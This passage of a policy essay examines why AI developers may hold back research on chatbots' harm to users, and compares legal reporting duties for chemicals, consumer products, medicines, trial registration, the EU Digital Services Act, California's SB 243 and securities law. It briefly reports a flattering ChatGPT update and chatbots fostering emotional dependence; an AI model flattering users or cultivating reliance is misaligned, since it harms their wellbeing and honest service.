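Researchers sometimes filter their own findings. OpenAI's safety researchers told the *New York Times* that the company's study with MIT had given them the idea of prompting people in very long sessions to take a break. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the researchers weren't sure how hard to push the product team for it. Three employees said that some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. OpenAI set the idea aside for months, until after reports of severe effects on some users.

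The colleagues had a point, since the study's main adverse finding was a correlation, but OpenAI did not need proof that long sessions cause harm before trying a reminder on some users.

Researchers at OpenAI can escalate safety concerns through a formal process. In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), OpenAI asks employees to discuss safety concerns with colleagues first. If that fails, they can go to the compliance team, anonymously if they prefer, and OpenAI forbids retaliation against anyone who does so in good faith. The compliance team consults experts and can refer the matter to senior leaders, an internal safety advisory group or a committee of the board.

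In this process, the compliance team checks only whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. OpenAI states that this is not a formal investigation. In April 2025, the people who approved the update knew about the testers' unease and launched it anyway. Had the compliance team made this check then, it might well have concluded that nothing had gone wrong.

An employee whose managers refuse to publish a study is in an even weaker position. OpenAI defines a safety concern as a possible risk of harm from its technology, and a decision not to publish a paper doesn't clearly qualify. The employee may take concerns to regulators or legislators without telling OpenAI. But the company lists leaks to the media as misconduct, and its policy recognises protection for going public only in limited circumstances, such as under European Union law.

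### Review before publication

The best on-the-record description of publication review at an AI developer comes from Miles Brundage, who spent more than six years at OpenAI, mostly on policy research, and left in October 2024. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that OpenAI was now so prominent, and "its outputs reviewed from so many different angles", that he found it hard to publish on everything that mattered to him. He had helped write several versions of the company's publication rules and thought some limits were reasonable. He did not name any paper that OpenAI had blocked, and he had other reasons for leaving.

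In December 2025 WIRED reported, relying mainly on anonymous sources, that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do. Four sources said the change had contributed to at least two people leaving the economic research team, according to the extract in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. One of them, Tom Cunningham, left in September. WIRED's sources said his farewell message described a tension between rigorous analysis and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. Cunningham declined to comment, and OpenAI said it had only expanded the team's scope.

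WIRED also obtained a message that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, sent to staff after Cunningham left. Kwon argued that OpenAI was more than a research institution because it put AI into the world, so "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes". He said it should "build the solutions" as well as raise problems, but he did not tell anyone to avoid difficult subjects.

Kwon was right that people expect this of a company. But if OpenAI used his argument to decide what to publish, it would favour findings that come with a remedy. Its 2025 estimates of users in crisis met that test, since the company announced better replies in the same post. Under the same test, OpenAI would not publish evidence of a harm it does not know how to fix, even though outside researchers might be able to help.

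Brundage confirmed that the economists were also moving from his group to a new chief economist. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, which drew on WIRED's report, the chief economist reports to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs and a specialist in damage control. Staff who work under him can guess which results will be welcome without being told. The team has since reported that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. That result is consistent with the accusation of self-censorship, but equally consistent with the team publishing everything it found.

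Google DeepMind faced similar complaints in April 2025, when the *Financial Times* reported that it had tightened its publication rules. The newspaper cited seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). According to an excerpt in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), "strategic" papers about generative AI face a six-month embargo, and authors often have to convince several staff members that a paper deserves publication.

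Requiring several approvals can stop many papers even if no single reviewer is strict. If a paper needs five approvals and each reviewer independently passes 90% of papers, only 59% will get all five. Delays can also make findings outdated. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, so a study of it held back for six months could describe a chatbot two versions old.

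Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports researchers' claims that DeepMind held back work showing Google's models performing worse than others and, more surprisingly, work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Perhaps the company held back the work on OpenAI to avoid retaliation. If large developers withhold unfavourable findings about each other's models, the public loses comparisons from some of the people best able to make them. According to Berkowitz's *Shifting Tides*, DeepMind replied that its publication rules save researchers wasted effort by making clear early on what they can publish, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year.

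The two disputes concern research on lost jobs, which can reduce political goodwill toward a company, and a paper on a model's weaknesses, which can help a competitor, rather than users' wellbeing. If the unnamed sources are right, the disputes suggest that reviewers at both companies consider how a paper will affect the company as well as whether it is sound. A study of lonely users would give such reviewers at least as much reason to hesitate, because it could also become evidence in court. Still, OpenAI published its estimates of users in crisis the month after Cunningham left, so its reluctance to publish economics research evidently did not extend to every unwelcome subject.

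### Reasons to publish anyway

Researchers usually want to publish, and a company that prevents them may lose them. Brundage said he left partly so that he could publish freely. Openness can also attract staff. According to The State of AI, a website that covers the industry, a researcher named Coxon joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety and found the safety work there sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving ahead.

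A reputation for admitting to problems may also help a developer attract customers, because a business choosing a chatbot for thousands of employees has little means of testing how it will affect them.

Publishing can also help a company influence regulation. Legislators who want to limit emotional reliance need a way to measure it, and they may adopt a measure the company has already designed and knows how to do well on. But officials have good reason to distrust research that always favours the company paying for it. Brundage himself wrote that people are right to question policy ideas from industry because of its financial conflicts of interest. Publishing some adverse findings therefore makes a company's other claims more believable.

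The fear of leaks is harder to assess. OpenAI's managers must expect them, given how many employees talk to reporters. Publishing first lets a company give its own explanation, but not choose the headline. OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT on the same day as Common Sense Media's critical tests, and *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered both but led with the tests. OpenAI's frank post about the flattering update is a poor example of pre-empting a leak, because millions of people could already see the problem for themselves. If the update had made users slightly more dependent over a year, no one outside the company would have known that testers had raised a doubt, and OpenAI would have had much less reason to write about it.

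### Why some developers publish more than others

Anthropic has given its societal impacts team the job of publishing this kind of research. The team, which The Verge profiled in *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything*, studies how AI affects people and has no direct counterpart at OpenAI or Meta. Deep Ganguli, who leads it, described its task as finding "inconvenient truths" and sharing them with the public as well as with Anthropic's leadership.

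Someone whose job is to publish will at least ask why a paper is late. But The Verge's *Anthropic’s quest to study the negative effects of AI is under pressure* reports that the team had only nine of the company's more than 2,000 people, and raises the question of whether executives would listen to it. Anthropic's formal promises are also looser than Ganguli's. In its *Voluntary Commitments*, Anthropic says it shares "some of" its research on emerging risks, which leaves it free to choose what to share.

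OpenAI has no such team, and its study with MIT came from safety researchers who wanted to understand a new voice feature. The two companies both publicly claim to exist for the sake of safe AI, so silence would embarrass them more than it would a company that has never made that claim. Google and Meta also have large older businesses that a chatbot scandal could damage, and Meta has already seen its internal research used against it.

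Google had promised at an international summit to report publicly on its models' risks, but it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the usual safety document and published a simplified six-page version three weeks later, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). OpenAI had also been weeks late with the document for its Deep Research tool earlier that year, according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025).

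### When a finding threatens revenue

The State of AI argues that warning about human extinction has done Anthropic little commercial harm, and has even helped it by setting it apart from other developers. Customers have no reason to sue over a catastrophe that has not happened. A finding that a company's current product harms its users would be far more damaging commercially, so candour about extinction risk is weak evidence of how the company would handle such a finding.

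The best evidence that these motives can survive a conflict with revenue is that in March 2025 OpenAI published the link between heavy ChatGPT use and loneliness, even though the finding concerned its most devoted users. But OpenAI could publish the correlation without giving up any usage, and the proposal for break reminders, which might have reduced use, stalled inside the company.

In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told all staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we’ve ever seen" and that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees with access to the message. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year. OpenAI says it aims for "healthy engagement" and that people come back because ChatGPT is useful. That is surely true of many users, but the number of daily users also rises when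 people come back because they have become dependent.

Legal risk has grown too. The Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) reports that several states subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 over the safety of its users, while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. An adverse study published at such a time would reach both investors and prosecutors.

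Most of the adverse findings that OpenAI and Anthropic have published concern a small share of users or involve a problem the company can fix. Anthropic's trial with programmers comes closest to an exception because it tested an ordinary use of a product the company sells. Neither company seems to have published evidence that everyday use of its chatbot makes a typical customer lonelier or less happy. There may be no such effect, but no public case yet shows whether either company would disclose one.

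## Legal duties to study and report

American law requires online services to report any child sexual abuse material they find on their systems to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a nonprofit clearinghouse, but does not require them to search for it. In 2023 Apple made 267 reports, while Facebook and Instagram made more than 29 million. Encryption and differences in how people use each service explain part of the gap, but Meta also scans for such material far more widely than Apple does. Zuckerberg complained in 2021 that reporting abuse made Meta look worse than its rivals, which is an effect of this law.

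A knowledge-triggered duty is a legal duty to report relevant information only once a company has it. The company can therefore comply by learning nothing, which is usually cheaper than investigating and reporting what it finds. A duty to study requires a company to investigate its product's effects whether or not anyone has found harm, so a company that has done no research is already in breach.

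Lawmakers often prefer knowledge-triggered duties because nobody has to specify what research companies should do, and most companies never file anything. For a duty to study, someone has to choose the question, the method and the schedule, and a vague duty may produce only paperwork.

To make adverse findings about chatbots public, a law has to require companies to look for them and stop companies from reporting only the results they like. It also has to apply equally to competing companies, because otherwise a company that reports looks worse than rivals that don't.

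### Eleven thousand late studies

Since 1977, section 8(e) of the US Toxic Substances Control Act has required anyone who makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) if they obtain information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical poses a substantial risk to health or the environment. The EPA currently gives them 30 days to report it.

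The information does not have to be conclusive. In 1991 the EPA complained that some companies were finding serious effects, such as tumours in laboratory animals, and then discounting them in light of other evidence. It told companies to report such effects before weighing the other evidence. Under a similar rule for social media, Meta would probably have had to report the pilot for Project Mercury, even if it sincerely thought participants' expectations explained the result.

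EPA staff screen each notice and put the nonconfidential parts in a public database. According to J. J. Keller's *Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026), a compliance firm's copy of the statute, the maximum civil penalty is $37,500 for each day of a violation, before adjustment for inflation. A company that is a year late with one study could owe $13.7 million.

Penalties on that scale can deter a company that is already late from coming forward. EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) records companies' complaint that the fines discouraged them from reviewing their old studies. The agency offered a one-time deal in which companies that searched their files would pay $15,000 for each late study of effects in humans and $6,000 for any other, up to $1 million per company. It also warned that it would pursue companies that did not join.

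Companies then submitted 11,000 studies, four times as many as in the previous 15 years, according to Wagner's *Commons Ignorance* (2004). EPA's *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment*, a statement prepared for a 2026 review of the reporting rules, counts settlements with 123 companies. That averages about 90 studies per company.

The companies already had these studies, so the episode is better evidence that they failed to report findings than that they avoided research. But some companies may not have known what was in their archives, and they had good reason not to check when each reportable study they found could cost them millions. The number of studies submitted also overstates the danger, because the penalty was capped and a company lost little by sending in every doubtful study it had.

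A new law on chatbots would face the same problem, because developers already have years of internal research. A similar amnesty from regulators' fines might lead them to disclose some of it, but families could still sue, and developers may fear lawsuits more than fines.

The amnesty did not address chemicals that no one had tested. The EPA expects about 35 companies to file about 550 notices a year. Nearly all reports come from large and medium-sized companies, mainly because they can afford toxicity tests, and the agency describes the burden on most small firms as "effectively zero". A company can therefore avoid the duty to report by not testing its chemicals.

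For decades, the EPA could order tests of industrial chemicals only if it already had some evidence of risk, which was hard to get without tests. GAO, Congress's audit office, testified in *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994) that obtaining the missing data placed a heavy burden on the agency. Congress made tests easier to order in 2016. *Legal Obstacles to Toxic Chemical Research* (Wagner and Gold, 2022) traces the problem to Congress's choice in the 1970s to regulate the risks of these chemicals as they appeared instead of requiring an assessment before sale. Lawmakers have so far taken the same approach to chatbots.

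Even a report that reaches the regulator may be of little use to the public. The EDF, an American environmental group, found that companies had claimed confidentiality for more than a quarter of substantial-risk notices, and that 80% of those claims covered the name of the chemical. For at least one notice in five, therefore, the public could not find out which chemical posed the risk.

### Treadmills and medicines

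A company that sells consumer products in the United States must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of getting information that reasonably suggests a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. If the company is unsure whether it must report, it may take ten working days to investigate. The maximum civil penalty is about $17 million for a related series of violations.

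In 2023 the exercise company Peloton agreed to pay $19 million for being late to report that one of its treadmills could pull people underneath it, and for distributing the treadmill after a recall. By the time Peloton reported the problem, it knew of more than 150 incidents, including the death of a child.

The Commission's rules treat a company as knowing whatever it would have discovered if it had taken reasonable care to check the complaints it received. The law covers "articles" and probably does not extend to chatbots. Under a similar rule for chatbots, OpenAI could not have avoided the duty to report by failing to investigate the first worrying emails its executives received from users in March 2025.

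This works only for harms that people complain about. A parent would complain about a treadmill that hurt their child, but a user who has slowly lost touch with friends might not complain.

The rules for medicines require manufacturers to study their products rather than rely on complaints alone. A company can't sell a new drug in the US until it has run clinical trials and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved the drug. After approval, the company must report side effects that are serious and unexpected within 15 days, and send periodic reports on the rest. The FDA can inspect the company's records, demand further studies, prosecute violations or withdraw approval.

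Two features of the drug side-effect rules would suit chatbots. A manufacturer must report a case even if it doubts the drug was the cause, and under the regulations a report is not an admission that it was. A manager can therefore report early without conceding a lawsuit. But the reports are a poor measure of how common a side effect is, because they don't count the people who took the drug without trouble, and because news coverage can prompt many more reports.

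Medical companies have nevertheless concealed harm. According to Wagner, the approved label for the diet drugs known as fen-phen reflected four cases of pulmonary hypertension, a dangerous disease of the lung arteries, although the company's safety officer knew of 37 more. A.H. Robins began selling the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, when devices did not need approval. Eight months later it started a two-year study in baboons, and it never gave doctors the results. One of eight animals died, and three of ten suffered a perforated uterus.

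Wagner also cites reports that antidepressant makers had left some unfavourable trials in children unpublished, so doctors were missing part of the research the companies had done.

### Registering a study before the results are in

Trial registration is a remedy for this kind of selection. A 2007 US law requires sponsors of most drug and device trials to enter each trial in a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. The entry names the primary outcome, the one result the sponsor will use to judge the treatment. Sponsors must generally report results within a year of collecting the last data on that outcome. The National Institutes of Health runs the registry, and the FDA can fine sponsors that don't comply more than $10,000 a day, though it has seldom used its powers.

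Once a trial is registered, outsiders know it exists, so silence about its results is more damaging, as in Dye's model. Registration also stops researchers from measuring twenty outcomes and presenting the one with the best result as the purpose of the study.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Before 2000, when researchers had registered none of the trials before publication, 17 of 30 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. From 2000 on, when researchers had registered all of them, 2 of 25 (8%) did.

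The trials' other results are the best evidence that registration mattered. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If researchers had been free to treat those measures as primary, they could have reported success in 12 to 14 of the trials (48% to 56%), close to the rate for the earlier trials. Seven of the 30 earlier papers did not specify a primary outcome.

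Kaplan and Irvin did not claim that registration caused the decline. Every later trial had registered and no earlier one had, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain it. Ordinary heart care was improving, which left less for a new treatment to add. The institute took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones, and it may have chosen questions whose answers were more uncertain. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out the possibility that later trials were harder tests because they compared treatments with other drugs, since about the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods.

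The timing raises another doubt. Eighteen of the 25 later trials began before 2000, but the registry didn't open to the public until February 2000, so researchers must have registered these trials after starting them. Registration could still have prevented them from switching outcomes after seeing the results, but it can't have influenced the trials' original design.

Larger trials could also produce fewer successes, because lucky results are less likely in them. *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* looked at 35 fertility trials. The share without a significant result rose from 60% in 2010–2015 to 75% in 2021–2025, while the share with at least 700 participants rose from 20% to 83%. The first period had only five trials, so the increase in null results may be due to chance. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, 33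 of 120 very large trials (27.5%) significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. By that standard, 57% was unusually high and 8% was unusually low.

Registration probably explains part of the drop in heart trials, but no one knows how much. Even a modest effect would matter for chatbot studies, because a company that surveys users about twelve feelings has many chances to find a favorable result. The OpenAI–MIT researchers registered their main questions voluntarily, which is one reason to trust their results.

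Extending the rule to all research on chatbot users would be difficult. Developers run A/B tests constantly, and a registry that included every minor design change would be useless. Lawmakers could limit the rule to studies that measure mood, relationships or dependence, but then a developer could avoid registering a study by leaving those questions out. Sattizahn says a Meta lawyer told him to do that with his surveys. Registration therefore works best alongside a duty to ask those questions.

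### Europe's duty to assess risks

European Union law formally requires some companies to study their products' effects on users. The Digital Services Act sets its strictest rules for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Even if no one has complained, these companies must assess the risks that arise from the design and use of their services at least once a year, and before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact. The law specifically includes risks to minors, to public health and to people's physical and mental wellbeing.

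The companies must also reduce the risks they find, pay for an independent audit every year and publish the assessments and audit reports, with confidential parts removed. The European Commission supervises them and can impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. In December 2025 it issued its first fine under the law, €120 million against X, for misleading verification badges, an inadequate advertising archive and obstacles to researchers, not for a poor risk assessment.

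These rules now apply to one chatbot, ChatGPT. The European Commission designated it a Very Large Online Search Engine on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, reports that it was the first AI chatbot designated and that OpenAI had until the end of November to comply.

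Europeans may learn less about ChatGPT's effects on users because its duties under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) are tied to search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that the duties will apply to ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Someone who confides in ChatGPT every night may never trigger a web search, so if OpenAI reads the duties narrowly, it could assess the risk of bad search results in detail and leave out emotional reliance. Searching and confiding would be hard to separate in practice, since one conversation can include both, and Vermeulen and Lemoine expect the Commission's supervision to settle many such questions over the coming months.

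The law is also unclear about how much research an assessment requires. A company can assess a risk by running an experiment or by holding a meeting and recording what its staff already believe. The law does not require a deactivation study or any other measurement of users. An auditor could reject a flimsy assessment, but the company chooses and pays the auditor.

The public will not see the result soon either, because publication follows the audit. The first platforms covered by the law completed their assessments in August 2023 and published them in November 2024. On the same timetable, OpenAI's first assessment would appear in early 2028 and describe a version of ChatGPT that people had long since stopped using.

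### California counts referrals

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time, and requires their operators to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to a crisis service and what procedures they have for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. The office will post the data online.

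The duty applies every year, whether or not the company knows of any harm. It also requires operators to use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thinking, so they have to look for this kind of harm. But the number of referrals is a bad measure of suicidal thinking because it depends on how many suicidal users a company detects. Suppose two companies each have 100,000 suicidal users, and each refers every suicidal user it detects once. One company detects 80% of them and reports 80,000 referrals, while the other detects 40% and reports 40,000. A journalist comparing the figures would conclude that the more careful company has twice as many suicidal users.

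California could correct much of this by requiring each operator to report its total number of users, the share of real cases its detector catches, and the share of its alerts that are false alarms. Operators still would not have to publish anything about loneliness or dependence, or about what happened to people after the referral.

Enforcement of the reporting duty looks weak. A user injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, but hardly anyone could show that a missing annual report had injured them. According to JCOTS, several advocacy groups withdrew their endorsement of the law after changes requested by industry, including exemptions for smart speakers and video games. Some analysts fear that the exemptions could even cover mainstream chatbots.

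Sixteen states passed chatbot laws in the first seven months of 2026, and several, including Colorado, Connecticut, Oregon and Washington, modelled theirs on California's. Most of the bills that JCOTS reviewed would require warnings that the chatbot is not human, crisis procedures and some form of reporting, often an annual account of safety measures and adverse incidents. The state's attorney general would enforce them, but attorneys general are often short of staff, and the states lack a technical agency to define vague terms.

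New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires reasonable efforts to detect suicidal users but lacks some of California's reporting requirements, Mills Rodrigo notes. Illinois, Nevada and Tennessee have banned AI systems designed for mental health treatment, but the bans do not cover general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which many people use to discuss their mental health.

Two bills that Virginia considered in 2026, neither of which became law, show how much the wording matters. One would have required companies to tell the attorney general within 15 days about any known death, suicide attempt, severe injury or psychiatric emergency linked to a chatbot, with penalties of up to $50,000 per day of violation. Companies seldom know what happens to users after a conversation ends, and this rule would have given them no reason to find out. The same bill would have made companies detect users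 becoming emotionally dependent, but JCOTS's summary mentions no duty to report how many they found.

The other Virginia bill would have required companies to publish a list of incidents, quarterly figures on matters such as mental health referrals, and the findings of their safety tests. Companies would have had to produce the quarterly figures even if they preferred not to know them. The requirement to publish test findings was riskier because it could have discouraged companies from testing, as in Polinsky and Shavell's model.

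JCOTS has since recommended a stronger version, in which companies would file an assessment of their chatbots' emotional and relational risks with the state's behavioural health department. State officials would work with companies and academic experts to develop guidance for the assessments. After a year, JCOTS would review whether anyone had learned anything from the reports. Few reporting laws include such a review, but the EPA's experience suggests that they should.

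### What a company must tell its investors

Securities law can apply to adverse findings that no safety law covers. A company listed on a US stock exchange must describe the main risks to its business in its prospectus and annual reports. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 10b-5 also forbids false statements about facts that would matter to a reasonable investor, and statements that mislead by omitting such facts. The SEC and shareholders who lost money can sue over violations.

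None of this requires a company to tell investors everything they want to know. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the rule against half-truths. A company risks liability when it reassures investors with statements that its own files contradict.

A company can also get into trouble by describing a known problem as a possibility. Facebook warned investors that other parties might misuse its users' data when it already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. In 2023 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue over that warning, and the Supreme Court left the ruling in place the following year. A chatbot developer that has done no research can honestly write that its product "may" make some people dependent, but it would take a legal risk by writing the same thing after a study showed that the product does.

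Frances Haugen relied on this body of law in 2021, when her lawyers filed at least eight complaints with the SEC arguing that Facebook's statements to investors conflicted with its internal research, including its research on teenage girls. No American regulator was responsible for Instagram's effects on teenagers' mood, but the SEC can act against a misleading statement on any subject that matters to investors. No enforcement action resulting from the complaints is publicly known.

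Securities law's condition that information be important to investors excludes many harms to users. A harm that affects one user in a thousand may be terrible for those people but have no visible effect on profits. Such a harm becomes important to investors mainly when it threatens to bring lawsuits, regulation or a loss of customers.

Anthropic became fully subject to these rules when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Buyers who lose money because of a serious misstatement or omission in a prospectus can generally recover from the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. This gives Anthropic's lawyers a strong reason to check what it tells investors about user harm against its researchers' findings, but also a reason to want fewer findings. Google and Meta have been in this position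 for years. A privately held developer files no annual report, but the rule against fraud still applies when it sells shares.

### Who else has to report

The table applies the three tests to each set of rules.

| Rules | Make the company look? | Stop selective reporting? | Bind rivals equally? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical risks, section 8(e) | No | Partly; companies must report signs of serious risk, but many claim confidentiality | On paper, but only companies that test have much to report |
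| Consumer product hazards | Only by checking complaints | Partly; companies must report hazards they know of or should know of | Yes |
| Medicines | Yes, before sale | Partly; the FDA sees more than the public does | Yes |
| Trial registration | No | Largely, if someone enforces it | Yes, for the trials it covers |
| EU Digital Services Act | Yes, but the company chooses how | Partly; an auditor checks the company's account | No; ChatGPT is the only chatbot with its own designation |
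| California's SB 243 | For suicidal thoughts only | No; the count depends on the detector | Only operators of companion chatbots, with exemptions |
| Securities law | No | Only when silence makes another statement misleading | Listed companies have the heaviest duties |

The rules for medicines work best, because the approval process requires companies to do research and the trial registry makes it hard to hide that the research took place. Every competitor with a new drug must do the same, so no one thinks worse of a manufacturer for running a trial. But a drug stays the same for decades, while OpenAI updated one model's personality five times in about a year. Requiring a full trial before each update would either stop most updates or turn the trials into a formality. A yearly study of users, whatever version they have, would suit chatbots better.

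The EU's rules could increase the reputational penalty OpenAI faces for disclosing risks that its competitors don't. If OpenAI reports in its assessment that some users become dependent on ChatGPT, the public will have no matching document for Claude or Character.AI. Google Search, Instagram and X were already designated under the rules, so the chatbots inside them may receive some scrutiny. But standalone companion apps, where the risk of emotional reliance is probably greatest, don't have to produce an assessment unless they reach 45 million users in the EU. That threshold makes more sense for risks to elections, which grow with a platform's audience, than for a product that can seriously harm a small number of devoted users.

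State laws cover smaller companies, but if each state defines an incident differently, the reported figures will not be comparable. Congress could set a single definition. One bill, the SAFE BOTs Act, would have the federal health department study how chatbots affect minors' mental health for four years, so no single company would have to report alone. It would also block states from legislating on the same matters. In August 2026, JCOTS listed the bill as introduced but not passed.

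The Federal Trade Commission already has a power it could use to treat rivals more evenly. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Meta, Instagram, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain what they had done, if anything, to evaluate the safety of their chatbots as companions. A company that had done nothing would have had to say so. The commission left out Anthropic and issued the orders only once, but the same statute also allows it to demand annual reports. It could ask every large developer the same questions each year, including how many users the developer had followed over time and what it had measured. The commission would have to withhold trade secrets, but it could publish a combined summary of the companies' answers.

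## Outside access, protected reporting and independent funding

A law that makes a company report its products' effects on users still leaves the company to design the study, run it and write it up. In 2020 Facebook gave up much of that control for one large project, letting outside academics decide how to interpret the results of its experiments and promising not to block any of their papers.

### The 2020 election project

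The project examined how Facebook and Instagram affected people during that year's US presidential election. Professors Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker led the academic side and chose 15 other researchers. The company put in $20 million, according to CJR's *Meta let researchers study whether it stokes polarization. The results were polarizing* (2023), but the academics took no pay from it.

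Academics had the final say over each paper's analysis and wording, and an academic was always the lead author. The team registered its plans in advance. Meta's executives were not supposed to see the first results until a few weeks before publication. Participants in the experiments gave informed consent, which Facebook had not sought for its 2012 experiment on emotions.

Most of the papers are about politics, but *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) is about mood. It describes the largest deactivation study so far, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults. The researchers offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off the app for the six weeks before the election. The rest got $25 to stay off for only the first week. After the election, participants reported how often they had felt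 happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

People who gave up Facebook for six weeks reported slightly better moods than people who gave it up for one week, a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the six-week group would have a better score than a random person from the one-week group 51.7% of the time. For Instagram, the improvement was 0.041 standard deviations, which was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for testing 61 outcomes. The Instagram improvement seemed to come mainly from women under 25, but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

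This is close to the study that Meta abandoned in Project Mercury. Meta objected that participants' expectations might explain the improvement in the Mercury pilot. In the election project, both groups gave up the app for at least a week, so everyone knew they were in a study of quitting social media. Expectations are therefore a less likely explanation, though Allcott and colleagues accept that they can't rule them out.

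Eight of the paper's authors listed Meta as their affiliation, so the company's staff helped to publish evidence that people felt a little better without its products. This is good evidence that a joint study can publish an adverse finding. But the finding was mild, and it appeared in April 2025, almost four and a half years after the last survey. The project was still producing papers almost six years after the 2020 election. In July 2026, *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) reported on misinformation during that election.

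### What Meta could still refuse

The project's official observer, Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, spent more than 500 hours watching its meetings. Hendrix (2023) interviewed him about his conclusions in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. Wagner thought the research was rigorous and trustworthy, but he called the arrangement "independence by permission" and did not recommend it as a model.

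Meta could turn down requests on privacy or legal grounds. It let the academics switch off or reorder parts of the product, but not invent new features that might work better. The academics could check the code and watch Meta's staff run it, but they never had the raw data on individual users.

They also relied on Meta's staff to tell them what was possible. One team asked for data on who followed whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data. This may have been a misunderstanding. But former employees had told Michael Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything else. Outsiders who don't know what data a company has will struggle to ask precise questions.

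Meta's researchers recommended finishing the platform experiments first, and told Michael Wagner that they expected the resulting papers to show the smallest effects. The academics also had reasons to agree, because experiments are quicker to analyse and easier to publish in a leading journal. Still, because of this order, many headlines about the first four papers, published in July 2023, suggested that Facebook was not to blame for America's political divisions.

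Meta encouraged that reading. Clegg wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* that there was little evidence that "key features of Meta's platforms alone" cause harmful polarisation. Michael Wagner replied that no serious researcher had claimed they did so alone. The academics had persuaded Meta to hold the statement back until the papers were out, but their control over the papers did not cover Meta's statements about them.

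### A feed that changed during the experiment

One of the first four papers compared Facebook's ordinary feed with one that showed the newest posts first. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. The share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ordinary feed, which made it appear that Facebook's algorithm protected users from misinformation.

Around the election, however, Meta made 63 temporary changes to the ordinary feed to limit false claims of voter fraud, and the paper did not report them. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues used another dataset from Meta and found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% after 3 November (*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, 2024).

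To estimate roughly how much this could matter, suppose the newest-first feed contained 100 units of untrustworthy content and the ordinary feed averaged 59 over the whole experiment. The temporary changes could have affected 51 of the 91 days. If they cut untrustworthy content by 24% on those days, the ordinary feed would have averaged about 68 without them. That is still less than the newest-first feed, but by 32% instead of 41%. This is only an illustration, because the two studies define untrustworthy sources differently.

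Nobody has shown that Meta made the changes to influence the study, and the wish to prevent unrest after an election would be enough to explain them. But in a joint study, the company controls the product used as the comparison, and it doesn't have to register changes to that product the way researchers register their plans. This problem would be worse in a six-month study of a chatbot, because the developer might replace the model twice before the study ended. In *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?*, Munger argues that platforms change too quickly for anyone to repeat studies like these, and that the law should instead require companies to measure and disclose their own effects.

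### What Transluce needed from the companies

Transluce asked companies for less than the election researchers had, because its August 2026 evaluation used 157 simulated users and did not require any company to experiment on its customers. Automated judges scored the chatbots' replies for 14 kinds of behaviour that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

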